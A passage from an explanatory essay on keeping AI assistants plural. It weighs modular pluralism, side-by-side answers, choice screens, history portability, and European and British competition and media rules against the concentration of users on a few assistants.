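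Other researchers keep the viewpoints in separate models. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng et al., 2024) pairs a large model with several small ones, each tuned on text from a different community. The large model can summarise all their responses, pass on the one that best fits a user's request, or weight the responses to match a population. A missing community can add its own small model without retraining the rest. But the owner of the large model still decides which communities to include and how to summarise their views.

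All these methods need a way to separate questions of fact from questions of value. Users want one answer about a drug dose and several views on rent caps, but many political questions involve both facts and values. Developers also have little commercial reason to adopt these methods if buyers choose models by their scores on tests where each question has one right answer.

### Getting people to meet the differences

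Different models don't help people who use only one, and several measures could bring them into contact with others.

*Side-by-side answers* would show replies from two companies' models to the same question, so users would get a second opinion without first having to suspect an error. This roughly doubles the computation and the reading, and if the two answers are 0.8 similar, the user gains only about a tenth of an extra viewpoint. A product could instead show the second answer only when the two differ in substance, but users would then take its absence as confirmation, which is unsafe when models share errors. Companies also have little reason to display a rival's work.

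*A choice of assistant at set-up* would copy the screens that the EU's Digital Markets Act has required since 2024, on which European phone users choose a browser and a search engine. Evidence from search engines suggests that the effect would be small. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found that making Google users choose actively led only about 1% of them to switch to Microsoft's Bing. Paying people to use Bing for two weeks had a larger effect, and about a third chose to keep it. If a choice screen moved one percentage point of users from ChatGPT to Claude, the effective number of main assistants in Zou's survey would rise only from about 2.4 to 2.5, before allowing for similarity between the assistants.

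*Easy switching* addresses the advantage an assistant has when it already knows its user. A rule that let people take their stored history to a rival would have helped the wildlife photographer who didn't want to teach Claude about his love of birds. But that history might also reveal a user's politics to the new assistant, which could then tailor its answers as the old one did. Someone who wants an independent second opinion would do better not to transfer it.

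European regulators have started to remove barriers to rival assistants. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into a Meta policy that kept rival AI providers off WhatsApp's business service. In January 2026 it began proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has. These cases concern fair competition, so they could succeed even if every assistant gave the same answers on contested issues such as rent caps.

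*Media-plurality rules* aim at viewpoints more directly, but lawmakers wrote them for publishers and broadcasters. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which took effect in August 2025, requires national authorities to assess how media mergers affect pluralism. An assistant that gains users without a merger triggers no such assessment. Britain has extended its merger rules to online news, but they also don't cover growth without a merger.

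In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google a special status in search that allows the regulator to impose rules on the company. The designation covered AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed choice screens for search and a right for publishers to keep their pages out of AI Overviews. That right would protect publishers' bargaining power, but answers could draw on a narrower range of sources if the best outlets withdrew.

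A stronger rule could require widely used assistants to present a range of views on contested questions, as broadcasting law in some countries requires of television news. Someone would have to decide which questions are contested and which views to include. A government that made those decisions would gain the kind of control over every assistant at once that having independent companies is supposed to prevent. In the United States, such a rule would probably also face a First Amendment challenge. Two more modest rules would require companies to publish their full system prompts and to give auditors access to the products people use. Neither would tell an assistant what to say, and either would have made it easier to catch the unpublished line in Grok's instructions before July 2025.
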